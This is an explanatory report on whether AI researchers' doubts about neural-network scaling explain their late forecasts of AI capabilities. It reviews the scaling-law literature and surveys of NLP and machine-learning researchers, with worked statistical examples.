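# Researchers' beliefs about scaling and their forecasts of AI capability

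## What is the claim, and what evidence would support it?

Systems such as ChatGPT run on neural networks, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer tunes the parameters until the program's output fits a set of examples. Scaling means improving a neural network by using more parameters, more training data and more computing power to train it. AI researchers have long disagreed about how far this can go. Some expected larger versions of existing systems to reason and understand language. Many others thought that scaling existing methods would not be enough for reasoning, language understanding or general intelligence, a belief this report calls "doubt about scaling".

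Many AI capabilities have since arrived earlier than most forecasters expected. Doubt about scaling is a plausible explanation, since researchers who thought the main method would fail presumably predicted that its results were far off. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern made an early version of this charge in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), writing that AI researchers have "no coherent model of how AI progress happens". The explanation combines several claims, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

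### The case for scaling

The historical argument comes from Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and found that general methods using more computation repeatedly beat methods built on human knowledge. Most computer-chess researchers tried to build in human understanding of the game, but a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods that did more computation beat methods built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that building in human knowledge helps at first, but progress then plateaus. Meanwhile computation keeps getting cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it overtake those built on human knowledge.

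A quantitative argument followed within a year. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, a number that says how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The loss fell along a smooth curve as the models grew. With enough data, it followed

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The exponent for computing power is smaller still, at 0.050, so halving the loss would take about 2^20 times as much computation, roughly a millionfold increase. Whether a network of a given size was deep or wide made little difference.

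A believer in scaling can point to a trend in these numbers that held over more than six orders of magnitude, while a doubter can point to steeply diminishing returns and argue that nobody can safely extend the curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local empirical models, not universal theorems. The disagreement depends on how much a small drop in loss improves a model's abilities, which Kaplan and colleagues left open. They noted only that smooth improvement in the loss might hide qualitative changes in what a model can do.

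GPT-3, which the AI company OpenAI announced in May 2020, gave people who believed in scaling their best evidence up to then. It had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2, and it could do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported fairly smooth gains on many tasks, though not all, as the model grew. GPT-3 still did little better than chance on some tests that required comparing two sentences.

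Gwern used GPT-3 to argue for a strong scaling hypothesis, which holds that, given an architecture that scales, ever larger networks will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on so many different problems. On Gwern's account, a network learning to predict text first picks up which letters are common, then spelling, then which words go together. Each step removes a good deal of error, and the errors that remain are rare and hard to fix. For example, a model that always writes "she" for a woman called Janelle improves by less than 0.02 bits per character on one that guesses between "he" and "she", yet any reader would notice the difference. People predict text at about 0.7 bits per character, and to match them a model would have to get right the passages that depend on causation, people's motives or a long chain of reasoning. Tiny improvements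 in the loss could therefore reflect much of what people mean by intelligence.

This shows what a sufficiently good predictor would need, but not that any affordable network will become one. Gwern conceded this and listed ways scaling might fail: the world may have too little text, the networks may be too small, or the architecture may stop improving. Gwern had also expected the gains to tail off before GPT-3's size, and knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively where its new abilities would appear. People who believed in scaling expected progress but had no timetable for it.

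### The grounds for doubt

One reason given is that a system needs a strong inductive bias to learn language, meaning built-in assumptions that favour some solutions over others before it sees any data. The standard example is universal grammar, the idea that people are born with a framework for language.

A second ground is that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends by it. Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people chatting over it. The octopus manages small talk, but when the other person is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it does not know what sticks are. More messages would not help, in their view, because messages contain only the language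 and not what the speakers intend by it. The argument does not cover systems that also learn from images or through a robot body, and Bender and Koller allow that language models may become components of a full solution.

The third ground, that reasoning needs symbols, is older. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, contrasted neural networks with classical theories of mind, in which thoughts have parts that combine by rules, as words do in a sentence. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, gives a small demonstration of what can go wrong without such rules. A simple network is trained to copy binary numbers, but it sees only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, it typically answers 1110. It has learned that the last digit is always 0, where a person would have learned to copy the input. Marcus also replies to Sutton that chess,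 Go and speech recognition are closed problems, while common sense is open-ended. The demonstration uses a much simpler kind of network than GPT-3, so it shows that this failure is possible, but not that larger language models must share it.

### Why doubt does not imply a slow forecast

These arguments all concern what kind of system can work. Forecasting a date from them requires a further premise about how soon someone will build such a system.

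Suppose a capability can arrive in two ways, by scaling existing methods or by new methods, and suppose for simplicity that the two are independent. If s is the probability that scaling delivers it by a certain year and m the probability that new methods do, the probability that it arrives at all by then is

P = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − m)

Suppose a doubter gives scaling a 5% chance of success and new methods 40%. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95 × 0.60 = 43%. A believer who gives scaling 40% and new methods 5% gets the same total. The two disagree about nearly everything that matters in research but make the same capability forecast. Assuming independence has little effect on the result. The total would be 40% if the less likely route succeeded only when the other did, and 45% if the two never succeeded together.

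A doubter expects slow progress only if they also believe that the methods that would replace scaling are far off. If the doubter's figure for new methods falls from 40% to 10%, the total drops to 14.5%, even though their view of scaling hasn't changed. A believer can also expect slow progress, if they think the computers that scaling requires are decades away.

Some people do hold these combinations of beliefs. Brown and colleagues had just built the largest language model of its day when they wrote that scaling pure text prediction was "likely to hit limits". They suggested adding human feedback, reinforcement learning or images. Combining a scaled-up network with such additions can blur the line between the two routes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who argues that language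 models of the present type cannot reach human-level intelligence. In 2024 he nevertheless said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", while warning that it could take much longer. Gwern described the AI company DeepMind as holding a weak scaling hypothesis, on which researchers must invent the parts of a mind one by one and can then scale each part. He guessed that this would take another decade or two, which points to the 2030s if counted from 2020. This is an outsider's interpretation of DeepMind's view, but the position is coherent.

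People easily confuse three kinds of claim about scaling. A view about sufficiency concerns whether scaling existing methods would be enough. A view about research priorities concerns whether the field should spend more or less effort on scaling. A dated forecast concerns when a capability will arrive, or how likely it is by some year. Marcus argues that scaled-up deep learning will not suffice and that researchers must therefore refocus on knowledge and reasoning. The first is a view about sufficiency and the second is about priorities, and neither is a dated forecast. Sutton's essay gives advice about methods and also contains no dated forecast. A view about sufficiency does not settle priorities, since a researcher may think that scaling would work and still object to its energy use, or think it insufficient and still want more of it as one ingredient. The main survey of the field's opinions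 on scaling, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) about sufficiency and priorities in separate questions and did not ask when any capability would arrive.

Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between whether scaling will keep producing gains and whether those gains will amount to general intelligence. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, says that several participants expected much larger models to keep getting better at learning from a few examples. Someone could expect this and still doubt that scaling is sufficient for general intelligence.

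### Three links, and the data each one needs

The claim that doubt about scaling explains the field's underprediction (its tendency to forecast capabilities too late) requires three things to be true. Doubters must have given later dates than believers, their doubt must have caused the later dates, and the effect must have been large enough to account for much of the error in the aggregate forecast, which combines many people's answers into a single figure, such as the median.

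To show that people who doubt scaling gave later dates, a survey must ask the same people for their view of scaling and their date for one clearly defined capability. Surveying one group about beliefs and another about dates is not enough, however large the surveys are. The camps described by Sarma and colleagues are not independent evidence of a link between belief and date either, because the dates are part of the descriptions. "Scaling maximalists" are described as expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the late 2020s or early 2030s, where AGI means AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. "Paradigm shift advocates", who want more than scaling, are described as expecting it anywhere from the 2030s to the 2050s or later.

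With paired answers in hand, the usual statistic is a rank correlation (Spearman's ρ), a number from −1 to +1 that says how closely two orderings of the same people agree. Here are five invented researchers:

| Researcher | Rank by doubt (5 = most) | Forecast date | Rank by date (5 = latest) | Gap between ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2035 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2030 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2045 | 4 | 1 |
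| D | 4 | 2040 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 2060 | 5 | 0 |

The squared gaps add up to 4. With n people and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared gaps) / (n(n² − 1)), so here ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, which means the two orderings agree closely. If E had said 2300 instead of 2060, ρ would still be 0.8. This is useful because AI forecasts often include a few very distant dates. But five forecasts only months apart could also produce a ρ of 0.8, so we can't conclude from a strong rank correlation that doubt added many years to the forecasts.

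A causal claim needs more evidence than a correlation. Academics might doubt scaling and give late dates for unrelated reasons, or cautious people might do both. The forecast could also influence the belief, if someone who expects slow progress concludes that scaling will fail. The best data would come from recording each researcher's belief before their forecast, then following them over time to see whether the date changes when the belief does. An experiment could go further by showing new evidence about scaling to some researchers, chosen at random, before asking everyone for dates. Researchers' written reasons help a little, although people are not always right about why they believe things.

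The size of the effect can only be judged by comparing forecasts with outcomes. This requires forecasts from both doubters and believers about milestones whose outcomes are now known. The milestones should be narrow, checkable tasks, such as transcribing speech as well as a person. The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If one forecaster gave a milestone a 10% chance by a certain year, another gave it 60%, and it happened by then, they would score (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. If it had not happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.36. Because the Brier score penalizes errors in both directions, a bad score does not by itself show underprediction. Showing that also requires checking whether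 the probabilities were too low on average, or the predicted dates too late.

Even a clear difference between the groups may explain only a small part of the total forecast error. In a hypothetical example, a milestone arrived in 2025. Doubters, who made up 80% of the forecasters, had predicted 2040 on average, and believers had predicted 2036. The average error is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 11 = 14.2 years. If every doubter had answered like a believer, it would have been 11 years. Doubt would then account for 3.2 of the 14.2 years, or about 23%, even if it caused the whole gap between the groups. No study so far appears to have measured researchers' beliefs about scaling first and then scored the same people's forecasts, so the real figures have to come from separate evidence about each link in the claim.

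## What did NLP researchers believe about scaling?

In May and June 2022, about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Michael and colleagues asked natural language processing researchers whether they agreed with 32 contested statements about their field. Of those who took a side, 83% disagreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field.

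The survey is the best available evidence of how common doubt about scaling was among these researchers. How common it was matters because a few people's doubts could not have changed the field's aggregate forecast much. The survey is much weaker evidence of whether doubters expected slow progress.

### Who answered

Michael and colleagues modelled their survey on the PhilPapers surveys, in which philosophers report their views on disputed questions. They called it a "metasurvey" because respondents also guessed what share of their peers would agree with each statement. They tested the questions on about 26 people, then advertised the survey on Twitter, by email, and through the mailing list and 2022 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body.

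Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. Michael and colleagues offered no neutral answer and told people to pick a side even if they had only a slight preference. The published percentages combine weak and full agreement, so someone who thought "depends, leaning negative" counts as disagreeing. People could also call a question ill-posed, say they knew too little to answer it, or decline to answer. The percentages leave out these responses, which made up less than 20% of the total on every question.

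Of the 480 people who completed the survey, the published results cover only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years. They were about 5% of the 6,323 people who met that criterion. With a random sample of 327, a result of 17% would be accurate to within about four percentage points. But these people chose to take part, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter. About three-quarters used Twitter to follow or discuss NLP. The United States had 58% of respondents but only 35% of ACL members, while Asia and the Pacific had 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Academics and students made up 73% of the sample, and people in industry 22%.

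These biases may have opposite effects. Scaling is strongly associated with industry, so including more industry researchers might have raised support for it. Including fewer Americans might have lowered support, since 61% of respondents in the United States thought that a model trained only on text could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. Weighting those two groups by their shares of ACL membership would lower their combined figure from about 52% to 47%. Michael and colleagues decided against such corrections, partly because the few people who answered from Asia were probably not typical of researchers there.

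### How common was the doubt?

The table lists shortened versions of the statements closest to the scaling debate, with the percentage of respondents who agreed with each and the average guess of that percentage.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling existing techniques will be enough for any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| Some important problems will require representations of linguistic structure | 50% | 38% |
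| Some important problems will require strong inductive biases designed by experts | 51% | 37% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| A model trained on images or other data as well could understand language | 67% | 60% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling | 72% | 58% |

Only 17% of respondents believed scaling would be enough, but respondents thought 47% of their peers did. This gap was the largest in the survey. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of large models gave a misleading picture of what NLP researchers believed.

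The full wording of the scaling statement is very strong. Agreeing with it meant believing that "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques", given all the data and computing power "that could come to exist this century", would be enough in practice for "any important real-world problem or application in NLP". A researcher who expected scaling to solve translation, summarization and question answering, but to fail on one important application in a language with little written text, should have disagreed.

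The statements about linguistic structure and expert-designed inductive biases have the opposite form, since a respondent could agree by thinking that just "some important real-world problems or applications" would require them. Linguistic structure means explicit representations drawn from linguistic theory, such as a diagram of how the words in a sentence relate. Expert-designed biases include universal grammar and symbolic systems. A single exception was therefore enough to reject the claim for scaling or to accept that structure was necessary, yet only about half of respondents thought expert-designed biases necessary. If we ignore small differences in who answered each question, at least 32% of the sample (83% minus 51%) rejected the claim for scaling without thinking these biases necessary, which is nearly 40% of all who rejected it. They must have had other reasons, such as a need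 for linguistic structure, better algorithms or a different way of posing the problems.

The statement about text-only models is closer to Bender and Koller's argument that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. Michael and colleagues asked whether respondents agreed that a model trained only on text, "given enough data and computational resources", could understand language "in some non-trivial sense". They deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked people to use the definition they thought the field should adopt. About half disagreed with the statement. Only a third disagreed when it covered models that also learn from images, sensor readings and similar data. So at least 16% of respondents seem to have objected to learning from text alone rather than to large neural networks in general.

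The share of doubters therefore depends heavily on the question. It is 83% on the scaling statement, 49% on the text-only statement and 33% on the statement about models with other kinds of data. Anyone estimating how far doubt moved the field's forecasts has to choose one of these definitions first.

Most of the people who rejected the scaling statement still thought large models were bringing AGI closer. Fifty-seven percent of respondents agreed that recent work on large-scale models, including language models, was a source of "significant steps toward the development of AGI". Only 17% thought scaling was sufficient, so at least 40% saw this progress but doubted that existing techniques would be enough. Seventy-three percent thought automation could plausibly transform society this century on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and by the same subtraction, at least 56% thought so but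 rejected the scaling statement.

The 72% agreement with the statement "Currently, the field focuses too much on scaling up machine learning models" is harder to interpret, because the statement is about research priorities. Outside its own group of questions, agreement with it correlated most strongly with the view that private firms have too much influence over the field (rank correlation +0.43). It also correlated with concern about the carbon footprint of large models (+0.38). Some of the 72% may therefore have objected to the cost or energy use of scaling without doubting that it works.

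### How the beliefs went together

Michael and colleagues computed rank correlations between every pair of statements. They ordered the answers from disagree to agree, with answers such as "ill-posed" in the middle. Leaving those middle answers out made almost no difference.

Views on whether text-only models could understand language turned out to be informative about much else:

| View that tended to accompany belief that text-only models could understand language | Rank correlation |
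|---|---|
| Recent work is a significant step towards AGI | +0.42 |
| Scaling is enough for any important NLP problem | +0.30 |
| The field focuses too much on scaling | −0.35 |
| Linguistic structure is necessary | −0.38 |

With 327 respondents, a correlation about 0.11 or more from zero is statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation for any of these correlations. They are still modest. The square of a rank correlation is the share of the variation in one ranking that a linear relation with the other accounts for, which is about 18% for +0.42 and about 14% for −0.38.

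The correlation of +0.30 with the scaling statement is a little stronger than it looks, because only 17% thought scaling sufficient, while 51% thought text-only models could understand. If the answers had been a plain yes or no, the correlation could have been at most about 0.44, even if everyone who thought scaling sufficient also thought text-only models could understand. In that case, two-thirds of the people who believed in text-only understanding would still have rejected the scaling statement. The real answers had more than two levels, so this maximum is approximate.

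Michael and colleagues thought these patterns suggested two types of researcher, the "LM optimist" and the "LM pessimist", where LM stands for language model. The optimist thinks that scaling could solve most NLP problems and perhaps lead to AGI. The pessimist thinks that the field overvalues scaling, that AGI is less likely, and that researchers should look to linguistics and cognitive science for ideas.

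They used principal component analysis to see how well this division described people. They represented each respondent as a list of 101 numbers, scoring answers from −1 for disagree to 1 for agree and coding facts such as country or job as ones and zeros. The first component is the weighted combination of these numbers along which respondents differ most. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

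The combination that came out first had these as its largest weights:

- text-only models could understand language (+0.36)
- models with other kinds of data could understand language (+0.29)
- the carbon footprint of large models is a major concern (−0.29)
- the field focuses too much on scaling (−0.28)
- linguistic structure is necessary (−0.26)

A person who agreed with the positively weighted items and disagreed with the negatively weighted ones would score high on this component. Michael and colleagues labelled it "Scaling Maximalism", but the statement that scaling is sufficient does not have one of the five largest weights, probably in part because so few people agreed with it that it did little to separate respondents.

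This component was the most important single division in the survey, but it accounted for only 11.7% of the variation in the data, about twice as much as the next component. The first eight components together accounted for only 41.1%, and it took 34 to reach 80%. Michael and colleagues concluded that sorting NLP researchers into camps for and against scaling would hide much of the disagreement within each camp.

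The next component, labelled "Concern about Fast Progress", explains 5.5% of the variation. Its two largest weights are on the statements that AGI should be a priority for NLP researchers and that recent work is a significant step towards it. Concern about easily misused systems and about carbon footprints also raised a person's score. So some researchers thought AI was moving towards AGI and worried about it, and this attitude was partly separate from enthusiasm for scaling. That is a reason not to treat a person's view of scaling as a stand-in for their view of progress, though the separation is not itself a finding, because the method makes components uncorrelated by design.

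Opinions varied more within demographic groups than between them. Women were more likely than men to think that linguistic structure is necessary (65% vs. 42%) and less likely to think that text-only models could understand language (37% vs. 58%). But no demographic trait correlated with any answer more strongly than 0.25 in either direction.

### Why the answers are not forecasts

Michael and colleagues did not ask when respondents expected AGI or anything narrower, so NLP researchers' dates have to come from other studies, including interviews. The scaling statement is a poor substitute for a dated forecast because it covers the whole century, and someone who agreed with it might not have expected the necessary computers until 2090.

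A few other statements did have deadlines. One was that an "NLP winter" would come within ten years, in which funding and job opportunities in NLP research and development would fall by at least half from their peak. Thirty percent agreed, but only 7% agreed more than weakly. Sixty-two percent agreed that a winter would come within 30 years.

The 30% who expected a winter did not necessarily expect slow progress. Michael and colleagues give three possible reasons for expecting a winter: innovation might stall, a few rich laboratories might monopolize the ability to improve the best systems, or NLP might stop being distinct from the rest of AI. Progress could be very fast in the last two cases.

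The ten-year period ends in mid-2032, and so far there is little sign of such a collapse. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) described hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and the energy to run it, and AI spending has grown since. However, these figures don't measure NLP jobs and research grants, which could become impossible to count separately if NLP merges into general AI.

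Sixty-one percent of respondents thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would take clear inspiration from "specific, non-trivial results" of the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. On average, respondents had guessed that 42% would agree. The result surprised Michael and colleagues, who thought the most-cited systems of 2022 took little from cognitive science beyond rough ideas of neurons, attention and tokens, all much more than 50 years old.

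That prediction cannot be settled until 2030. At the end of 2026, the leading systems are still large neural networks of a fairly general design, so the evidence so far counts against the majority. Someone could still argue that training models to reason in steps draws on psychology, and the prediction is worded too loosely to settle the disagreement. In 2030, researchers could compare the accuracy of people who doubted scaling with that of people who didn't. But the prediction is about where ideas come from, and a person could get that wrong while predicting the pace of progress well.

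Respondents were also asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. The largest share, 33%, chose better problem formulation and task design, and 27% chose hardware and data scaling. Better algorithms and better ways of collecting and labelling data came next. More people expected scaling to produce the decade's most influential advances than expected it to be sufficient for everything. Again, we can't infer a date for any capability from these answers.

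The "surprisingly popular" rule would turn the guesses about other people's opinions into a kind of forecast. It selects the answer that gets more support than the crowd predicted. The reasoning is that people who know an unfamiliar truth also know that most others will get it wrong, so a correct minority view tends to get more support than predicted. Here the rule would select disagreement with the scaling statement, since 83% disagreed when the guesses implied only 53%. It would also select the views that structure and expert-designed biases are necessary. Michael and colleagues mention the rule but decline to treat its answers as true. It works best when a well-informed minority already knows a fact, but no minority had access to the answer about scaling in 2022, and the rule's record on predictions is mixed.

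The answers need some caution even as statements of belief. Michael and colleagues chose strongly worded statements associated with known camps, and they suggest reading the responses as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior". A researcher tired of hearing about ever larger models might have rejected the scaling statement partly to show which side they were on, and their private forecast could have been quite different. Michael and colleagues also doubt that the combined opinions of NLP researchers are a reliable forecast of future events.

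### What later surveys found

The survey came before ChatGPT and GPT-4, so views may have changed since. When Michael and colleagues published the final version in 2023, they noted that more training data had brought further gains, but also that the best models used new techniques. One was Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model partly on an AI system's feedback about whether its answers follow written principles. The scaling statement was about established techniques, so new ones make it harder to judge whether the statement was right. If a model succeeds through larger scale combined with a new training method, both those who agreed with the statement and those who disagreed can cite it as partial support.

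As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the survey. A repeat would be feasible, since *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (2025) reports identical surveys of 149 NLP and machine learning researchers in 2022 and 2024. Those surveys were about whether researchers could reproduce each other's results, so they don't show what researchers believed about scaling. Two other surveys were closer to the subject, but they put different questions to different people.

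The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body, ran a survey for a report on the future of the field. A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 people answered the survey. According to AAAI (2025), 67% of respondents gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research, and 53% were in North America. Brookings, a think tank, reports that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general intelligence.

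The 83% and 76% figures come from different questions, so the difference between them does not show a decline in doubt. In 2022, respondents said whether they agreed with a statement about every important problem in one field, while AAAI respondents rated how likely scaling was to produce AGI. Someone who gave it a 30% chance could reasonably have chosen "unlikely". It is also uncertain how many people answered the AGI question. Brookings describes the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents, but respondents chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% took those on AI with a physical body, so the AGI question may have had far fewer than 475 answers.

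Another AAAI question was also answered by a self-selected group, the roughly 260 people who chose the reasoning questions, most of whom said the topic was relevant to their own research. Asked for the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques needed to reach human-level reasoning, 61.8% said at least half and 38.2% said a quarter or less. The self-selection and the large minority are reasons to doubt the strong consensus that The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* described. It is also unclear what it would mean for half of a system's techniques to be symbolic. Still, the result suggests that the old argument that reasoning needs symbols had many supporters in 2025.

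Fortune contrasted the 76% with the predictions of company leaders, including Anthropic head Dario Amodei's statement that AGI "could come as early as 2026". The two claims do not strictly conflict, since a researcher could accept both by expecting a new method very soon. Most of the 76% probably did not expect one, but that cannot be inferred from their answers to this question.

The other survey was about a different term, "intelligence". Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, collected complete responses from 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. The respondents came from NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields, and most were academics in north-western Europe or North America. Only 29% agreed that current systems built on large language models were intelligent, and about 40%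 said the same of future systems "based on a similar technology".

Of the two questions, the one about future systems comes closer to measuring doubt about scaling, and about 60% gave the doubtful answer. If nobody thought future systems would be less intelligent than current ones, then about 85% of those who denied that current systems were intelligent expected future ones not to be intelligent either. So most of the scepticism extended beyond the flaws of the models in use at the time. But strong disagreement fell from 31% for current systems to 16% for future ones, which Højer and colleagues point out could reflect reluctance to make firm predictions.

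Views on whether current systems were intelligent seem to have depended on career stage, field and research goals. About 77% of senior researchers denied that they were, as did 86% of respondents in computational linguistics, while about 56% of students thought they were. The 16% of respondents whose research goals included creating intelligent technology were more likely to call both current and future systems intelligent. Working towards AI may make people more optimistic about it, or optimists may choose that work. Højer and colleagues found no significant differences by career stage or field in views on future systems.

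They also suggest that opinion about language understanding had changed since 2022. Only about a third of their respondents marked understanding as something current systems lacked, whereas Michael and colleagues had found an even split over whether a text-only model could understand language. The comparison is weak because the 2022 statement was about what some model could do with enough resources, while the later question was about what existing models lacked. Leaving a box unticked is also different from saying that a system has the ability. In the same list, 47% did not mark a physical body as lacking, even though ChatGPT has none.

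## Do researchers who doubt scaling give later dates?

There is only weak evidence that researchers who doubt scaling give later dates. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked 170 people in 2012 and 2013 which research approaches they favoured and when they expected human-level AI. They found no "relevant correlations" between the two answers. Later interviews and surveys contain some hints of a connection, mostly in comparisons between groups, but none reports a correlation between individuals' views of scaling and the dates they gave.

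### What 97 researchers said in 2022

In February and March 2022, a few months before the NLP survey, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers about advanced AI. Gates picked 92 at random from papers submitted to two leading conferences and found the other five through recommendations.

Gates described recent progress, including GPT-3, and asked whether AI would ever have the cognitive abilities to replace all current human jobs, and if so when. Gates mentioned that today's methods might scale all the way to that point or might hit a limit and need a change of paradigm, and asked for a date whichever happened, so researchers who doubted scaling could still give an early date. But the published analysis by Gates and Maheen Shermohammed does not group the dates by whether people expected current methods to be enough or a new paradigm to be needed.

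Seventy-five percent said at some point that such AI would come. Of these, 32% said within 50 years, 40% said in 50 to 200 years, 18% said it would take longer, and 28% gave a very wide range. These four figures add up to more than 100% because some people gave more than one answer.

No interviewee who worked in NLP was in the group expecting AGI within 50 years. This is consistent with doubt about scaling leading to late dates, since 83% of the NLP researchers surveyed a few months later rejected the claim that scaling would be enough. But the survey and the interviews covered mostly different people, and the interviews did not systematically record views on scaling.

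The result could also be chance. To compare fields, the analysis gave each person one answer. Anyone who had expressed a very wide range went into a "wide range" category, and everyone else got the earliest period they had mentioned. Of the 93 people with an answer, 19 were in the under-50 group. About 13 interviewees described their own work as NLP or translation. If we drew 13 people at random from the 93, the probability of getting none of the 19 would be

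(74/93) × (73/92) × … × (62/81) ≈ 0.04

Google Scholar profiles and personal websites put about 12 people in NLP instead, which raises the probability to 0.05.

These figures would be fairly good evidence if somebody had singled out NLP before seeing the data. But the analysis covered twelve fields with at least three people each, and any field with nobody under 50 years would have attracted attention. The same calculation for all twelve gives an expected 1.2 such fields. There were three: NLP, interpretability (the study of how AI systems work inside) and near-term AI safety. The last two had only about eight and six people, so their zeros are weak evidence. Of the seven fields with ten people or more, only NLP had a zero. The probability that at least one of the seven would have a zero by chance is just under 20%, though this is approximate because some people belonged to several fields.

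Two other results make a special explanation for NLP less convincing. Among researchers whose profiles and websites placed them in optimization, nobody gave a date under 50 years either. Optimization researchers study the mathematics of finding the best solution to a problem, and they have no obvious stake in whether a machine can learn language from text. Computer vision researchers were the most inclined to say that AGI would never come. The rank correlation between working in vision and saying that AGI would come was −0.33 (p = 0.001, with no correction for the many correlations tested). No correlation between working in NLP and that answer reached even the usual threshold of p = 0.05.

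The zero for NLP may also depend on the rule for assigning answers to categories. Four people mentioned a date within 50 years but went into the "wide range" category because they also expressed great uncertainty. If any of them worked in NLP, at least one NLP researcher considered an early date possible.

Twenty-two percent of interviewees thought AGI would never come, most commonly because they could not see it happening based on current progress. The people who gave this reason both doubted current methods and made a pessimistic forecast. But to learn whether doubters generally give later dates, we would also need to know how many of the people who expected AGI had the same doubt. Someone who thought current progress would not lead to AGI but expected a new method by 2060 would count among those who said AGI would come, and would not have been asked why it wouldn't.

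The coding of the interviews was also rough. One person assigned most of the labels, with some help and corrections from Gates, and nobody checked them all. Whoever labelled a transcript could see the interviewee's field and other answers, so expectations about NLP researchers could have influenced the labels for ambiguous answers. The two ways of assigning fields also often gave different results. Some of these problems can be fixed, because eighty-three interviewees agreed to share their transcripts. One group of coders could classify each person's view of scaling while another, working separately, classified their dates.

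### Existing paradigms and the distance to AGI

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, used 42 of these interviews to write a questionnaire. Field had a language model extract the main objections to concern about AI risk, then turned the most common ones into nine statements. The 111 participants, mostly academics, rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI in the survey as AI that is better at science, engineering and mathematics research than the best human scientists.

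One statement was that existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI, and 27% agreed. Another was that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 42% agreed. The average ratings were as follows:

| Group | Existing paradigms can produce AGI | AGI is too far away to worry about |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers | 3.57 | 1.86 |
| Academics | 2.40 | 3.18 |
| Industry | 2.29 | 2.93 |
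| Everyone | 2.54 | 2.98 |

Safety researchers had the most confidence in existing paradigms and were the least likely to think AGI is too distant to worry about. Their averages differ from the academics' by about one standard deviation on each statement, a large gap.

This pattern rests on very few people. Field reports that 9% of respondents were safety researchers, which would be ten people out of 111. The averages for safety researchers probably come from only seven people, since all nine published averages are whole numbers of sevenths (3.57 is 25/7 and 1.86 is 13/7, for example). Even with seven people, both gaps are about two and a half times their standard error, so chance is not the most likely explanation. But most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and people may choose to work on AI safety because they already think AGI is feasible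 and near. It is therefore hard to know how far the pattern extends to anyone else.

The other two groups don't fit the pattern. People in industry had less confidence in existing paradigms than academics did, but they were also less likely to think AGI was too far away. Both differences are tiny. By the same arithmetic, there were 14 people in industry, and if two of them had each rated existing paradigms one point higher, industry would have been more confident than academia. So the apparent link between the two beliefs comes almost entirely from the safety researchers.

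The group averages also don't show whether the people in each group who doubted existing paradigms were the same ones who thought AGI was far away. Field writes that the belief that AGI is too far away was "highly correlated with other beliefs", but the written results give no coefficient for its correlation with doubt about existing paradigms. Field's diagram of the most strongly correlated beliefs includes neither of the two statements in the table. The beliefs it shows are about whether AI will have its own drives, whether people can switch it off and how serious the risks are.

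The overall percentages show that many people doubted existing paradigms but had some openness to AGI being near. Since 73% did not agree that existing paradigms can produce AGI, and only 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about, at least 31% held neither belief. Some of this 31% may have chosen the neutral answer.

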